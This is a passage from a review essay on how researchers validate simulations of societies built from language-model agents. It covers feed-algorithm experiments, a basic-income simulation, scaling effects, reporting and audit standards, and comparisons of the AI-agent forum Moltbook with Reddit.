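The average was −0.84, so about 92% of follows were between users in the same political group. Attention was also very unequal. The top tenth of users had 75% to 80% of all followers, and the Gini coefficient was 0.83, on a scale where 0 means everyone has the same number of followers and a value close to 1 means one user has them all. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but the correlation was 0.11, which accounts for only about 1% of the variation in follower counts.

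The researchers then tried six changes, in versions more extreme than a company would plausibly adopt. When they ordered the posts from unfollowed accounts by time instead of popularity, the Gini coefficient for followers fell to 0.51, and the most popular account had 56 followers on average instead of 203. But users still followed their own side as much as before, and the link between partisanship and influence grew stronger. Promoting posts that scored well on empathy and reasoning raised the share of follows that crossed group lines from about 8% to 13% and weakened the advantage of partisan users. It also made attention slightly more concentrated. Favouring posts with few reposts reduced inequality somewhat. Boosting posts from the other party, hiding follower and repost counts, and hiding biographies made little difference.

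Half of the feed in Larooij and Törnberg's original simulation was ranked by popularity, which is a recommendation algorithm. When they removed the ranking, the political sorting survived but much of the inequality disappeared. They conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms and may lie in the basic design of social media. Within the simulation, that conclusion holds for political sorting but not for inequality.

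The simulation produced three patterns that other researchers have described, and two other language models gave similar results. But Larooij and Törnberg compared it with real platforms only qualitatively and did not try to match measured figures, so nobody can tell whether 92% is realistic. It may well be too high, since simulated opinions tend to follow ideology too closely. Such figures can also depend on how the personas are worded, as in Ye and colleagues' network.

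They also didn't compare the effect of any of the six changes with a field experiment, although such experiments exist. In one published in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with platforms to give real users chronological feeds. An experiment on some users can't show how followers would be distributed if the whole platform switched, which is why a simulation is attractive. But a researcher could switch the feeds of only some agents and check whether they react as the human participants did. If the agents did, we would have more reason to believe the platform-wide result.

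Without that check, small effects are hard to interpret. Larooij and Törnberg treat the small effects they found as upper bounds because the changes they tested were so extreme. That is right only if agents react to a feed at least as strongly as people do, and Shao and colleagues' simulated respondents sometimes reacted to a message much more weakly than real people did.

In *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2026) recommend measuring the realism of the simulated users and of the network's mechanics separately, and reporting both scores beside any finding. They tested user realism by having a small Llama model imitate very active accounts on X. When the prompt included examples of a user's past replies, the sentiment of simulated and real English replies correlated at 0.39. Training the model on users' posts and replies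 raised this to 0.59. For German replies, the correlations were 0.07 and 0.25. A simulation validated in one language may therefore be unrealistic for the same platform in another.

### When the environment decides

Li and Tao argue that realistic users would not be enough, because the environment can determine the group outcome.

Suppose a feed has room for one post, and ten posts compete for it. Users arrive one at a time and either repost what they see or move on. The feed always shows the post with the most reposts and breaks ties at random. The first post to get a repost leads the others, so the feed shows it from then on. If users make 40 reposts in total, all 40 go to that post.

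If the feed instead shows the post with the fewest reposts, no post can get more than one repost ahead of another. After 40 reposts, each post has exactly four.

The users' personalities affect how long it takes to reach 40 reposts and which post wins under the first rule, but not how equal the result is. Perfect copies of real people would produce the same two distributions as agents that flip coins. Users of a real feed choose among many posts and have more influence, but Larooij and Törnberg's chronological feed shows a milder version of the same effect. Inequality fell sharply there even though the model and the personas stayed the same.

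The order in which agents act can matter just as much. Suppose 60 drivers take one road and 40 take another, and everyone prefers the road that had less traffic last time. If all 100 choose at once, they all crowd onto the second road, then all onto the first, and keep alternating. If they choose one at a time and see the current traffic, they end up split about evenly. Programmers often pick whichever schedule is more convenient.

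Li and Tao add incentives and starting information to the list. When a designer announces a new law in every agent's prompt, they all know about it on the first day. In reality, some people would hear about it late or never, and that may be why a policy fails. Li and Tao propose that a simulator should have separate, inspectable components for what agents see, when they act, the rewards and penalties for their actions, how the environment changes, and the starting conditions. A researcher could then change one component at a time.

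One objection is that this brings back the rigid assumptions of older agent-based models and uses the language model only to generate a description of a result the rules have already fixed. Li and Tao reply that a simulator without explicit rules still has assumptions, but they are hidden in prompts and software defaults. This is convincing, though it leaves open how much the agents contribute in any given case. An easy test is to replace them with agents that choose at random, since any pattern that remains comes from the environment. Much of the inequality in Larooij and Törnberg's network might remain, since they compare it to preferential attachment, in which popular items attract more attention because they are already popular.

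### A basic income

AgentSociety has a far richer environment. Each agent has a fixed profile and a changing record of its emotions, needs and money. It picks an action to meet its most pressing need, such as eating or seeing friends, and the code reports whether it succeeded. The agent then records the event and its own reaction, and updates its emotions. The language model also sets how much the agent is inclined to work and spend, which determines its working hours, monthly income and budget. Firms adjust wages and prices to demand, the government taxes income, and banks pay interest.

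To test a universal basic income, Piao and colleagues gave agents the demographic make-up of places in Texas and ran two simulations. In one simulation, every agent received $1,000 a month from step 96. Over the next 24 steps, these agents spent more and scored lower on a depression questionnaire than those in the other simulation. The researchers say these results resemble those of a real trial in Texas and validate the simulation's realism.

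The trial paid $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. AgentSociety's benchmark is the trial's paper on spending, *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets*. Two companion papers cover outcomes that matter at least as much. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) covers work, and *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) covers health.

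| Outcome | Real trial | Comparison with AgentSociety |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Rose by at least $300 a month | Direction only |
| Mental health | No improvement after the first year | Direction only |
| Working hours | Fell by 1 to 2 hours a week | None |
| Share of people in the labour market | Fell by 4.1 percentage points | None |

Almost anyone would predict that people who are given money will spend more, so getting that direction right is weak evidence. Supporters and opponents of a basic income disagree about its effect on work. The simulator calculates average working hours, so the researchers could have compared them. But it has no unemployment, so it could not have realistically shown the effect on employment.

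For mental health, the comparison depends on timing. If each step is a month, as the monthly budgets suggest, the second half of the simulation covers a period when the benefit in the trial had already gone. A simulation that matched the trial would show the agents' improvement fading by then too.

The trial and the simulation also tested different policies. The trial paid a thousand people spread over 19 counties, too few to move prices or wages. In the simulation, everyone received the payment and firms reacted to the extra demand. That reaction is a good reason to simulate a universal income, but it can't be checked against the trial's data.

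### A hurricane and an argument about guns

The hurricane experiment allows a closer comparison with real data. Piao and colleagues placed 1,000 agents in Columbia, South Carolina, gave them weather updates during Hurricane Dorian in 2019, and compared their daily trips over nine days with records from the location-data company SafeGraph. Before the storm, 70% to 90% of the agents travelled each day. That share fell to about 30% during the days labelled as landfall and then recovered. The real trips also fell and recovered, with some differences at the lowest point.

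Both series were normalized, so the comparison concerns the shape of the curve and not the number of trips. A rule that cuts travel in bad weather would give a similar shape, and AgentSociety has something close to one. Its movement code shrinks the area an agent considers when the weather is bad, and the paper's own example is heavy rain that keeps an agent within a kilometre or at home. A formula then picks the destination:

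probability of place j = (Sⱼ / Dⱼ^β) / sum of (Sₖ / Dₖ^β) over all places k

S is a place's attractiveness, D is its distance, and β sets how strongly distance deters people. If β is 2 and two equally attractive cafés are one and two kilometres away, the agent picks the nearer one 80% of the time. These rules are sensible, but they mean that less of the result can be attributed to the language model.

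The dates are also a problem. The days labelled as landfall, 31 August to 2 September, were the Labor Day weekend, when Dorian was near or over the Bahamas. It passed the South Carolina coast on 5 September. Some of the drop in real trips may therefore have come from the holiday. Comparing these trips with those on the same weekend in another year would help separate the holiday's effect from the hurricane's.

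In another of the paper's experiments, agents discussed gun control. Of those that received only messages from the opposing side, 89% became more moderate and the other 11% changed sides. Piao and colleagues suggest that exposure to opposing views could reduce polarization. They don't compare this with the 2018 field experiment by Christopher Bail and colleagues, which found that such exposure on social media can increase it. Agents that are persuaded by every argument would make almost any programme of dialogue look successful.

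The abstract of the journal version, accepted in July 2026, nevertheless presents the agreement with real experiments as proof that the simulator captures human behaviour and its mechanisms. Piao and colleagues have shown that one simulator can connect movement, money and messages, which is an engineering achievement, but the evidence that its policy results are right is much weaker.

### From tens of agents to thousands

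AgentSociety ran more than 10,000 agents with 5 million interactions. Of the roughly 492 daily interactions per agent, 466 were requests for information from the city map and only nine were messages to other agents. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) describes a larger simulator, OASIS, which models a social-media platform with up to a million agents and has shown polarization and herd effects. Size alone does not make such effects realistic, but a simulation that is too small can produce the wrong effects.

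Some cooperation depends on meeting the same person again. If people pair up at random for 50 rounds, two members of a group of 10 will meet between five and six times on average, but two members of a group of 1,000 will probably never meet. Retaliation and loyalty have no chance to work in the larger group, even though people would respond to them just as they would in the smaller one.

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, use this idea to predict how a mechanism will change with population size. Leaving interactions between mechanisms aside, the effect of a piece of social information is

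how often it reaches a decision × how much it changes that decision

Researchers can often calculate from the code what share of decisions relevant reports reach, and they can measure how much a report changes a decision by asking one agent at a time. If a bad report halves an agent's willingness to give, and relevant reports reach 75% of decisions, average giving falls by about 38%. If they reach 1.3% of decisions, it falls by less than 1%.

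In one experiment with rule-based agents, each victim of cheating told four others chosen at random. Relevant gossip was available for 75% of decisions in a group of 10 but only 1.3% in a group of 1,000, where its effect almost vanished. When a public record replaced private gossip, about 93% of decisions had the relevant information at every group size, and the effect persisted. The agents responded to the information in the same way in both cases. In large societies, courts, credit records and review sites do a similar job to the public record.

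The population size at which gossip failed was proportional to the number of people each victim told multiplied by how long they remembered. Telling twice as many people therefore doubles the population in which gossip can work. This rule held when agents had unlimited memory, but not in an earlier version of the test that had limited memory and a different definition of failure.

The evidence from language-model agents is more limited. In a donation game with eight agents, one of them programmed to keep everything, Wu and Xiao counted ten cases in which agents withheld a donation as a sanction. With 64 agents, they counted none in 945 opportunities. The larger group still had only one programmed defector, so the defector's share of the population also fell from an eighth to a sixty-fourth. The experiments with thousands of agents all used simple rules, and it remains largely untested whether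 a mechanism found among tens of language-model agents also works among thousands.

Unlike rule-based agents, language-model agents can also make different decisions depending on how a prompt presents the same facts. The stated size of the population made no detectable difference to the agents' decisions when a prompt gave only the number of people who had reported a partner, but it did when the prompt also gave the percentage. Two simulations of the same institution could therefore produce different results about whether it works in a large society because one designer wrote "five people" and the other added "2.5%".

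Li and Tao warn that scaling down can also remove rare groups that start a cascade, or leave the outcome dependent on a few well-connected agents. HiSim, a simulator of social movements, tries to avoid this by using a language model for 300 core users and simple rules for the other 700. That saves money, but the designer has to know in advance whose behaviour will matter.

### Before a field trial

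The best defence of these simulations is that the alternatives are slow and expensive. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) explains that researchers who want to change real users' feeds must either build a browser extension and recruit people to install it, or get help from platforms, which increasingly restrict access. The paper proposes comparing several interventions in simulation before testing any on people. Regulators also need ways to test platform designs. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess the risks of their services, and Münker and colleagues point out that simulation can test a harmful design without exposing anyone to it.

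Larooij and Törnberg's results, for example, suggest that a chronological feed might give extreme users more influence and that promoting thoughtful posts might concentrate attention on fewer people. A team planning a field trial could measure both effects with little extra effort, so it would lose little if the warnings proved false. Concluding that a change is safe because a simulation showed no harm is much riskier, because a simulation can't show job losses if it leaves out unemployment, or users quitting a platform if it doesn't let them leave.

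A policy forecast has to give the size of an effect and a credible range. Piao and colleagues call their simulator a "high-fidelity platform for policy outcome evaluation", but a government considering a basic income would need more evidence. The simulator would first have to reproduce the actual trial, with 1,000 recipients among many people who receive nothing, and predict the fall in working hours as well as the rise in spending. It would have to do this better than a simple economic model, and without being adjusted to fit the known results. One success could be luck, so it should also predict the effects of other cash programmes, including those that had no detectable effect on employment.

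Only then would it make sense to extend the payment to everyone and add the taxes that fund it. That step goes beyond anything the trials tested, so the forecast's range should widen. The range should also cover results from different models, prompts, schedules and population sizes, and perhaps from different dates. Wu and Xiao found that the share of agents who gave to a stranger rose from about 60% to 93% within days, although the model's name had not changed.

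## Standards from agent-based modelling

Modellers were debating when to trust a simulated society decades before anyone could fill one with language models. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) recall in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* that many early models rested on rules the modeller merely found plausible, that other researchers could almost never reproduce the results, and that some findings were caused by software bugs. The standards developed in response mostly apply to societies of language-model agents with little change. A few are harder to meet because they assume that the modeller can read and edit the agents' rules.

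### Fitness for a purpose

The simulation researcher Robert Sargent defined a model as operationally valid if it is accurate enough for its intended purpose across the situations in which people intend to use it. By this definition, a model can be valid only for particular uses. A traffic simulation whose flows are off by 10% may be accurate enough for choosing where to build a bridge but not for timing the lights at a junction.

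Bruce Edmonds and colleagues distinguish seven purposes for a model: prediction, explanation, description of a particular case, theoretical exposition (working out what a set of assumptions implies), illustration, analogy, and social learning, in which a group uses a model to reach a shared understanding. Each purpose needs different evidence, so problems arise when researchers justify a model for one purpose and use it for another.

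In *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026) object that researchers have judged simulations by how well they reproduce an outcome and then used them to test interventions. They give the example of a barometer, which helps to predict the weather but has no effect on it. Similarly, a simulation that predicts opinion polls could be useless for choosing a policy, because a policy has to act on causes.

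### Describing a model so that others can rebuild it

The most widely used format for describing an agent-based model is ODD (Overview, Design concepts, Details). Volker Grimm and colleagues introduced it in 2006 and revised it in 2010 and 2020. *VISA* (2026), a proposal for a more machine-readable format, lists ODD's seven elements. Schelling's segregation model is easy to describe with these elements.

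| ODD element | Schelling's model |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Show what pattern of settlement follows from a mild preference |
| Entities, state variables and scales | 138 counters of two kinds on a board of 13 by 16 squares |
| Process overview and scheduling | Discontented counters move, in a stated order, until all are content |
| Design concepts | Segregation emerges from individual moves |
| Initialization | Random placement |
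| Input data | None |
| Submodels | A counter is content if at least half its neighbours are of its own kind; otherwise it moves to the nearest square where this holds |

The last row contains everything the agents do. Nobody can write that row for a language-model agent, because its behaviour is a model's response to text that the code assembles at each step. Downes and colleagues designed ODD+LLM to fill this gap. It adds five blocks to ODD, covering the agent's memory and possible actions, its persona, the exact model and settings, each call to the model, and validation. The block on model calls replaces the missing behavioural rule. It records the fixed wording of the prompt, how the code turns each variable into text, how many memories the prompt includes, how the code extracts an action from the reply, and what happens when it can't extract one.

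Unreadable replies can change a result. In Ye and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, if the code couldn't read a reply, it retried once and then recorded a defection. If 5% of replies ended that way, an agent that always tried to cooperate would appear to defect in one round out of 20, and its partner might retaliate. In Downes and colleagues' own naming game, fewer than 1% of replies were unreadable, and the choice of fallback made no difference. Papers should therefore report both the fallback and how often the code used it.

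Downes and colleagues also reviewed 28 published simulations, checking whether a reader could determine each detail of a simulation from the paper and its linked files or would have to guess. Readers would have to guess how the code built prompts and read replies in 77% of cases, and no paper fully specified its main model call.

A new format won't fix this by itself. ODD has existed for twenty years, and many descriptions of ordinary agent-based models are still incomplete. A complete ODD+LLM description is also less useful than a complete ODD description. A reader can work out on paper what an agent following Schelling's rule will do, but even a full record of a model call only lets the reader repeat the call, which becomes impossible once the provider withdraws the model.

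### Several mechanisms, one outcome

Zhao and colleagues borrow an example that the philosopher Carl Craver used to show that a simulation can reproduce what a system does without reproducing how the system does it. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers. Sliding one along the other adds log a to log b, and because log a + log b = log(ab), the scale gives the product. The sticks give the right answer, but most people don't multiply that way.

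Grimm and colleagues proposed pattern-oriented modelling as a remedy in *Science* in 2005. The modeller compares each candidate mechanism with several patterns in the real system, preferably at different levels, and discards those that fail to reproduce them. For example, Steven Railsback and Bret Harvey simulated trout choosing where to feed in a stream under three rules: maximize growth now, minimize danger now, or pick the place with the best prospects of surviving and growing large enough to breed. Only the third rule reproduced all six patterns they checked from biologists' observations of real trout, such as moving towards the banks during floods.

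Suppose a wrong mechanism has a 30% chance of matching any one pattern. Requiring one match then leaves 30% of the wrong mechanisms, while requiring three leaves 0.3³, or 2.7%, provided the patterns are independent. In Larooij and Törnberg's simulated social network, for example, the E–I index and the share of follows within a political group measure the same thing, so matching both would rule out no more mechanisms than matching one.

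Language-model agents make this method harder to apply. A modeller can replace one trout rule with another and know exactly what changed. In a language model, the rule is somewhere in what *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* calls "opaque, uninspectable" weights. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) adds that the model interprets a description of behaviour rather than executing a fixed policy, so telling an agent to follow a different rule doesn't guarantee that it will. Researchers can still disable parts of the simulation, for example by hiding some posts or preventing agents from following anyone new, and see which patterns disappear. They should give a simulation less credit for reproducing famous patterns, which a model may have learned from its training data.

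### Rebuilding one model inside another

In 1996, Robert Axtell, Robert Axelrod, Joshua Epstein and Michael Cohen used Sugarscape, a simulator that Epstein and Axtell had designed for other purposes, to rebuild Axelrod's model of how culture spreads. They distinguished three degrees of agreement between two models. Numerical identity means that both models produce exactly the same numbers. Distributional equivalence means that the two sets of results are statistically indistinguishable, which researchers today would check with an equivalence test. Relational equivalence means that both models show the same relationships, such as larger groups taking longer to agree.

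Numerical identity usually can't be achieved with hosted models, because they can give different answers to the same request. Bin Tareaf used open-weight models in SILICA partly because others can run exactly the same ones. Relational equivalence is a more realistic aim, but it can fail too. The naming games in SILICA and in Ashery and colleagues' study have the same number of agents, number of names and memory length, but populations of Llama 3.1 agents reached a convention in Ashery's version and never in SILICA's standard one. Ashery's team used a larger version of the model and different prompts. To find out which difference matters, someone would have to remove them one at a time, as Axtell and colleagues did with their two models.

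*Sense and Sensitivity* (Ju, Williams and colleagues, 2024) compares language-model agents step by step with a classical model of opinions, the Hegselmann–Krause model. In this model, each agent's opinion is a number from −1 to 1. At every step, an agent adopts the average opinion of neighbours whose opinions are within ε of its own. With a large ε everyone ends up agreeing, and with a small one the population can split into camps that no longer influence each other.

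Ju and colleagues translated numerical opinions into phrases such as "moderately in favor of", had Llama agents read their neighbours' posts about free markets and planned economies, and converted the agents' new opinions back into numbers. With the original prompts, Llama 2 agents landed on the wrong side of the issue in 9% to 16% of updates. In a network where all agents were connected to each other, a small change in wording raised the error from 11.8% to 44.0%.

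The agreement is less impressive because the code selected the neighbours within ε, so the agents never had to decide whom to ignore, and that decision creates the camps. Each step also started from the classical model's opinions, so errors couldn't build up. The sensitivity to wording may also be less serious, because the reworded prompt was used to convert an agent's text into a number. The extra errors may therefore come from measuring opinions and not from how the agents formed them. The models were also old. A more informative test would use current models, let the agents choose whom to listen to, and start each step from the agents' own opinions.

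### Varying the settings and holding back data

A sensitivity analysis changes a model's settings to see how much the results depend on them. This is easy in a classic model of how a new product spreads, which Frank Bass published in 1969:

share of people who adopt this year = (p + q × F) × (1 − F)

F is the share of people who have already adopted, p is the influence of advertising, and q is the influence of other adopters. If p is 0.01 and q is 0.15, 1% of people adopt in the first year. Once half the population has adopted, another 4.25% adopt in a year. A modeller can vary p and q, plot the resulting curves, and choose the values whose curve best fits past sales.

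In *Too human to model*, Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2026) imagine rebuilding the Bass model of product adoption with 100 language-model consumers, whose personas include an enthusiast and a traditionalist. If the product spreads too fast, the modeller can't lower q, the Bass model's imitation parameter, and has to rewrite personas or prompts instead. Nobody knows how much more cautious "very cautious" is than "cautious". Researchers can still try many wordings and report the range of results, but they can't plot a curve between them or calculate which wording would fit the data best.

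Sensitivity analysis can also be expensive. Larooij and Törnberg consider 100 agents that each interact ten times per step for 100 steps, which takes 100,000 model calls. At 100 tokens (word fragments) in and 100 out per call, one run cost $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025 and $100 with GPT-4.1. Testing every combination of ten values for each of two settings, with ten repetitions, takes 1,000 runs and would cost $5,000 with the cheapest model or $100,000 with GPT-4.1. The paper gives the second figure as half a million, apparently by mistake. Prompts with a persona and a history are much longer than 100 tokens, so the cost could be far higher, although researchers can reduce it by running small models on their own hardware.

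Another standard is to test a model on data that wasn't used to set it up, as Cummins recommends for simulated respondents. With language-model agents, setup includes writing and revising prompts. The test data must also be absent from the language model's training data. Researchers usually can't check this, so the safest choice is results that became public after the language model's release.

### What studies have counted as validation

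Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies that used interacting language-model agents to reproduce human social behaviour. They found the studies through a search in March 2025 and the reference lists of the papers it turned up. Twelve studies relied mainly on the judgment of people or language models, 14 on a resemblance to well-known social patterns, and 12 on comparison with human data, with some overlap.

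Fifteen studies used only subjective checks. In some, crowdworkers rated whether conversations seemed human, and in others, GPT-4 rated the realism of another language model's text. Using GPT-4 this way is circular because it may share the faults it should detect. Most of the 35 studies also reported only a single run, so readers can't tell whether a second run would have ended the same way. Li and Tao similarly criticize papers that offer a few selected transcripts as evidence of realism.

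Larooij and Törnberg expect evidence of a simulation's operational validity to concern the mechanism or outcome that the simulation is meant to study, to include human data, and to hold over several runs. Even studies with human data often failed the first condition. For example, showing that agents' posts read like real ones does little to validate a study of a feed algorithm's effects. Those effects depend on what users share and whom they follow, so the researchers should compare the agents' sharing and following with that of real users.

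One person classified all the studies, so the exact counts are uncertain. About half the studies made some objective comparison with outside evidence, which Larooij and Törnberg consider an improvement on older agent-based models. But the literature is growing faster than anyone can check it. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) reports that a Google Scholar search for "LLM social simulation" on 31 March 2026 returned 4,200 results for that year alone.

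### Audits, grades and shared benchmarks

Ye and colleagues propose matching the amount of testing to the strength of the claim. Exploratory claims need the least testing, claims about mechanisms need more, and claims about policies need the most. Their audit scheme, TRAILS, lists eight kinds of design-level change and five kinds of representation-level change that researchers might test. No study could test every change, so they advise starting with those most likely to affect the claim.

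Following an accompanying audit card, the researcher states the claim, chooses the changes, and decides which of them correspond to real social conditions, all before seeing any results. The claim is then rated robust if it survives the changes, scope-limited if it holds only under some social conditions, implementation-sensitive if it depends on a choice that shouldn't matter, or inconclusive if the evidence can't settle the question. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the claim that agents cooperate stably was implementation-sensitive because it depended on the persona's layout. The claim that echo chambers form was scope-limited because it depended on the network.

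SILICA has three grades for claims. A claim is exploratory if it holds in the standard version of the game for at least one model. It is robust if the effect also keeps its direction in at least 80% of the altered versions and in at least three model families, and does not reverse when the payoffs make the familiar behaviour unprofitable. It is transferable if it also passes an equivalence test against human data and the transcripts are consistent with the mechanism found in people.

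None of Bin Tareaf's findings was graded transferable, and only the formation of conventions was graded robust. Even that grade is generous, because the finding qualified with exactly three model families, the minimum for that grade, and two of them, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, are successive generations from the same company. If they count as one family, the finding drops to exploratory. Bin Tareaf also left the grades out of the analysis plan he posted before the first run.

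The two schemes use the same words differently. SILICA allows an exploratory claim to rest on one model and one prompt, whereas Ye and colleagues want even exploratory work to show that the result doesn't depend on a single prompt, model or random seed. Neither scheme requires a "robust" result to match human data, and a journal that adopted either one would have to explain this to readers, who may well take "robust" to mean "true of people".

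*Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that the field should consolidate before it expands, with shared benchmarks, open data and reproducible evaluation. Shared benchmarks would let researchers compare simulators on the same task and stop them from choosing whichever test their own simulator passes. But published human results can end up in the training data of later models, so some of the data would have to stay private, at least for a time. A benchmark also tests fitness for one purpose, so a high score on predicting votes would be little help to someone studying rumours. Larooij and Törnberg point out that few agent-based modellers took up earlier proposals for common frameworks.

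### The complexity objection

A more basic objection is that language-model agents are too complicated to explain anything. Models are useful because they leave things out, and Zeng and colleagues use two imaginary consumers, Novy and Stony, to show what happens when a modeller puts the detail back. Each step of the Bass model is a year, so one chat between Novy and Stony has to stand for a year of conversation. They might talk about the weather, so the modeller has to tell them to discuss the product, and also has to limit the chat in case it never ends. If the modeller adds a rule that anyone who sees six advertisements buys the product, the conversation becomes unnecessary. The finished agents are more lifelike than rules but still noticeably unlike people, and it is hard to tell why they produce a particular curve. Larooij and Törnberg also worry that such simulations have neither the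 simplicity of a theoretical model nor the grounding of an empirical one.

Zhao and colleagues argue that an explanation needs only as much detail as the question requires. We can explain a traffic jam by how drivers brake without explaining how their brains work. An explanation can likewise include a language model whose inner workings we don't understand, as long as the researcher states which parts of the simulation correspond to which parts of society and gives evidence for those links.

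Researchers can sometimes recover an agent's rule without looking inside the model. Flint and colleagues did this for the naming game by measuring models' choices after every possible history. With two words and a memory of five rounds, there are 4⁵, or 1,024, full histories, which is few enough to test. Open conversation has too many possible histories to list. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) instead examines the model's internals, so that researchers can understand what drives an agent's behaviour and change it deliberately.

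The reply works best for questions about the environment, such as how a feed or a network affects a group, when researchers can measure the agents' relevant responses. It works much less well when the agents' reasoning is supposed to be the explanation. We can't learn from a simulation why an argument persuades people if nobody knows why it persuaded the agents. Zeng and colleagues still recommend the agents for mock trials, classroom role play and other uses in which the conversation itself is the point.

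### An invented study of polarization

Suppose users of a social network have split into two camps over a plan to charge drivers for entering the city centre, and researchers want to know why. They state that their purpose is explanation and that they will not forecast the effect of changing the network. They hypothesise that reading posts from one's own camp is enough to make the camp's opinions more uniform.

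The researchers have surveys and activity records from two cities, all more recent than the models' training data. They use the first city's data to choose settings such as how often agents post, and keep the second city's data for the test. They write an ODD+LLM description and save copies of the open-weight models they use.

They then list three possible mechanisms. In persuasion, users move towards the opinions of their own camp. In sorting, users keep their opinions but stop following opponents. In backlash, users respond to opponents' posts by moving away from their opinions, some much further than others.

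| Pattern | Real users | Persuasion | Sorting | Backlash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More replies stay within a camp | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Individual opinions change | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Opinions within each camp become more alike | Yes | Yes | No | No |

If the researchers had compared only the replies, all three mechanisms would have fitted. The language-model agents reproduce all three patterns, which points to persuasion. But nobody programmed the agents to follow any of these mechanisms, so the researchers disable parts of the simulation. Opinions still become more alike when agents can't change whom they follow, and when they see no posts from opponents, but they hardly do when agents see no posts from their own camp.

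The simulated effect is also about the right size. In the second city, the standard deviation of opinions within camps fell by 0.20 points among real users and by 0.23 in the simulation. The researchers used an equivalence test with a margin of 0.10, set in advance, which the simulation passes and a prediction of no change fails. When they put simple Hegselmann–Krause agents into the same network, these agents also reproduced the three patterns, so explaining the patterns doesn't require a language model unless the content of the posts matters.

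After getting this result with one model, the researchers repeat the study with models from two other companies and with several persona layouts. One of the new models gives the same result in every layout, but with the other, hiding posts from an agent's own camp makes almost no difference. The choice of model doesn't represent anything in either city, so the claim is implementation-sensitive on Ye and colleagues' audit card and exploratory by SILICA's grades.

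The researchers can conclude that like-minded posts made opinions within camps more uniform in simulations with two of the three models, and that this may explain what happened in the two cities. They can't conclude that it was the cause, because a mechanism they didn't consider might produce the same three patterns. They also can't advise the network to show people more posts from opponents, because none of their human data come from users whose feeds someone had changed. An experiment that changed the feeds of randomly chosen users would provide such data.

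## What agent societies show about populations of AI systems

Deployed AI agents often share one model and have had similar training. A simulation can therefore represent a population of AI systems even when its agents are too similar to represent people, or were trained on descriptions of the experiment. Researchers can also compare the simulation directly with deployed agents.

Simulations can still mislead us about how deployed agents will behave. In the naming game, populations running on different models settled on different words, so a result from one model may not hold for another. Deployed agents also have tools that laboratory agents lack, owners who want different things, and real money or data at stake, any of which could change how the group behaves.

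AI populations can also change in ways that human ones can't. An owner can start a hundred copies of an agent and delete them the same day, and a provider can replace the model behind all of them overnight.

### Moltbook and Reddit

Moltbook, launched in January 2026, is a discussion site for AI agents, copied from Reddit. Agents post in topic communities, comment on one another's posts and vote on them. Many join through OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs an agent on its owner's computer. The agent downloads an instruction file from Moltbook every 30 minutes and follows it, checking the feed and perhaps writing a comment or a post (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, *Form Without Function*, 2026). The owner controls the agent mainly by describing its identity, interests and style.

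*Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compares five communities that exist on both platforms: consciousness, philosophy, trading, technology and personal confessions. The data cover the two weeks after Moltbook's launch.

| | Moltbook | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Posts and comments per author | 14.8 | 2.3 |
| Share written by the most active 1% of authors | 47.7% | 13.5% |
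| Gini coefficient of activity | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Authors active in more than one of the five communities | 33.8% | 0.5% |

The last row partly reflects the study's design, because these five communities made up a much larger part of early Moltbook than of Reddit. But when Goyal and colleagues drew a Reddit sample with as many authors as Moltbook, only about 2.4% of the sample's most active users posted in several of the communities.

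Reddit was about 20 years old by then, so the platforms' ages could explain some of the differences. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) instead compared Moltbook's first six months with six months of Reddit in 2008, when Reddit had just begun to let users create communities. In this data, a quarter of Moltbook accounts commented at least once, compared with 41% of Reddit accounts. Accounts that commented wrote about 390 comments each on Moltbook and 62 on Reddit.

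They also used numerical representations of meaning to compare each community's name with the titles of its posts. Reddit's communities stayed closer to their names and differed more from one another, while on Moltbook the match between names and content weakened over time. Goyal and colleagues found that once they left out agents that posted in several communities, the Moltbook communities were at least as distinct as their Reddit counterparts. The similarity between Moltbook communities therefore seems to come largely from the same agents posting in several of them.

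Conversation on Moltbook was mostly one-sided. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days and found that 91.4% of authors whose posts drew comments never commented in their own threads. Only 3.3% of the links between accounts ran in both directions. They compare this with 22% to 60% on human platforms, but those figures come from other studies, and the lowest counts follows on Twitter rather than replies. Their crawler also missed some nested replies, which would make conversations look less mutual than they were. However, Di Ciocco and colleagues applied one method to both Moltbook and Reddit and also found more reciprocal exchanges on Reddit, so it is fairly safe to conclude that conversation is less reciprocal on Moltbook than on human platforms.

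### Whether agents change one another

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether Moltbook agents respond to feedback. They took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked out the three with the best scores and the three with the worst, and checked whether the agent's next ten posts were closer in meaning to the successful ones. On average they weren't, and the results were similar when the researchers shuffled the scores at random.

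The agents may have had little feedback to respond to. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 53.9% of posts received no upvotes and almost none received a downvote, so an agent's best and worst posts often had nearly the same score.

Li and colleagues also compared agents' posts before and after they commented on someone else's post. The later posts were no more similar to that post than the earlier ones were, and the same was true when both were compared with randomly chosen posts from the same day. This doesn't quite rule out influence. If agents tend to comment on posts close to what they are writing about at the time, their later posts would normally drift away from that subject, and influence could cancel the drift. The random posts don't correct for this because the agents didn't choose them.

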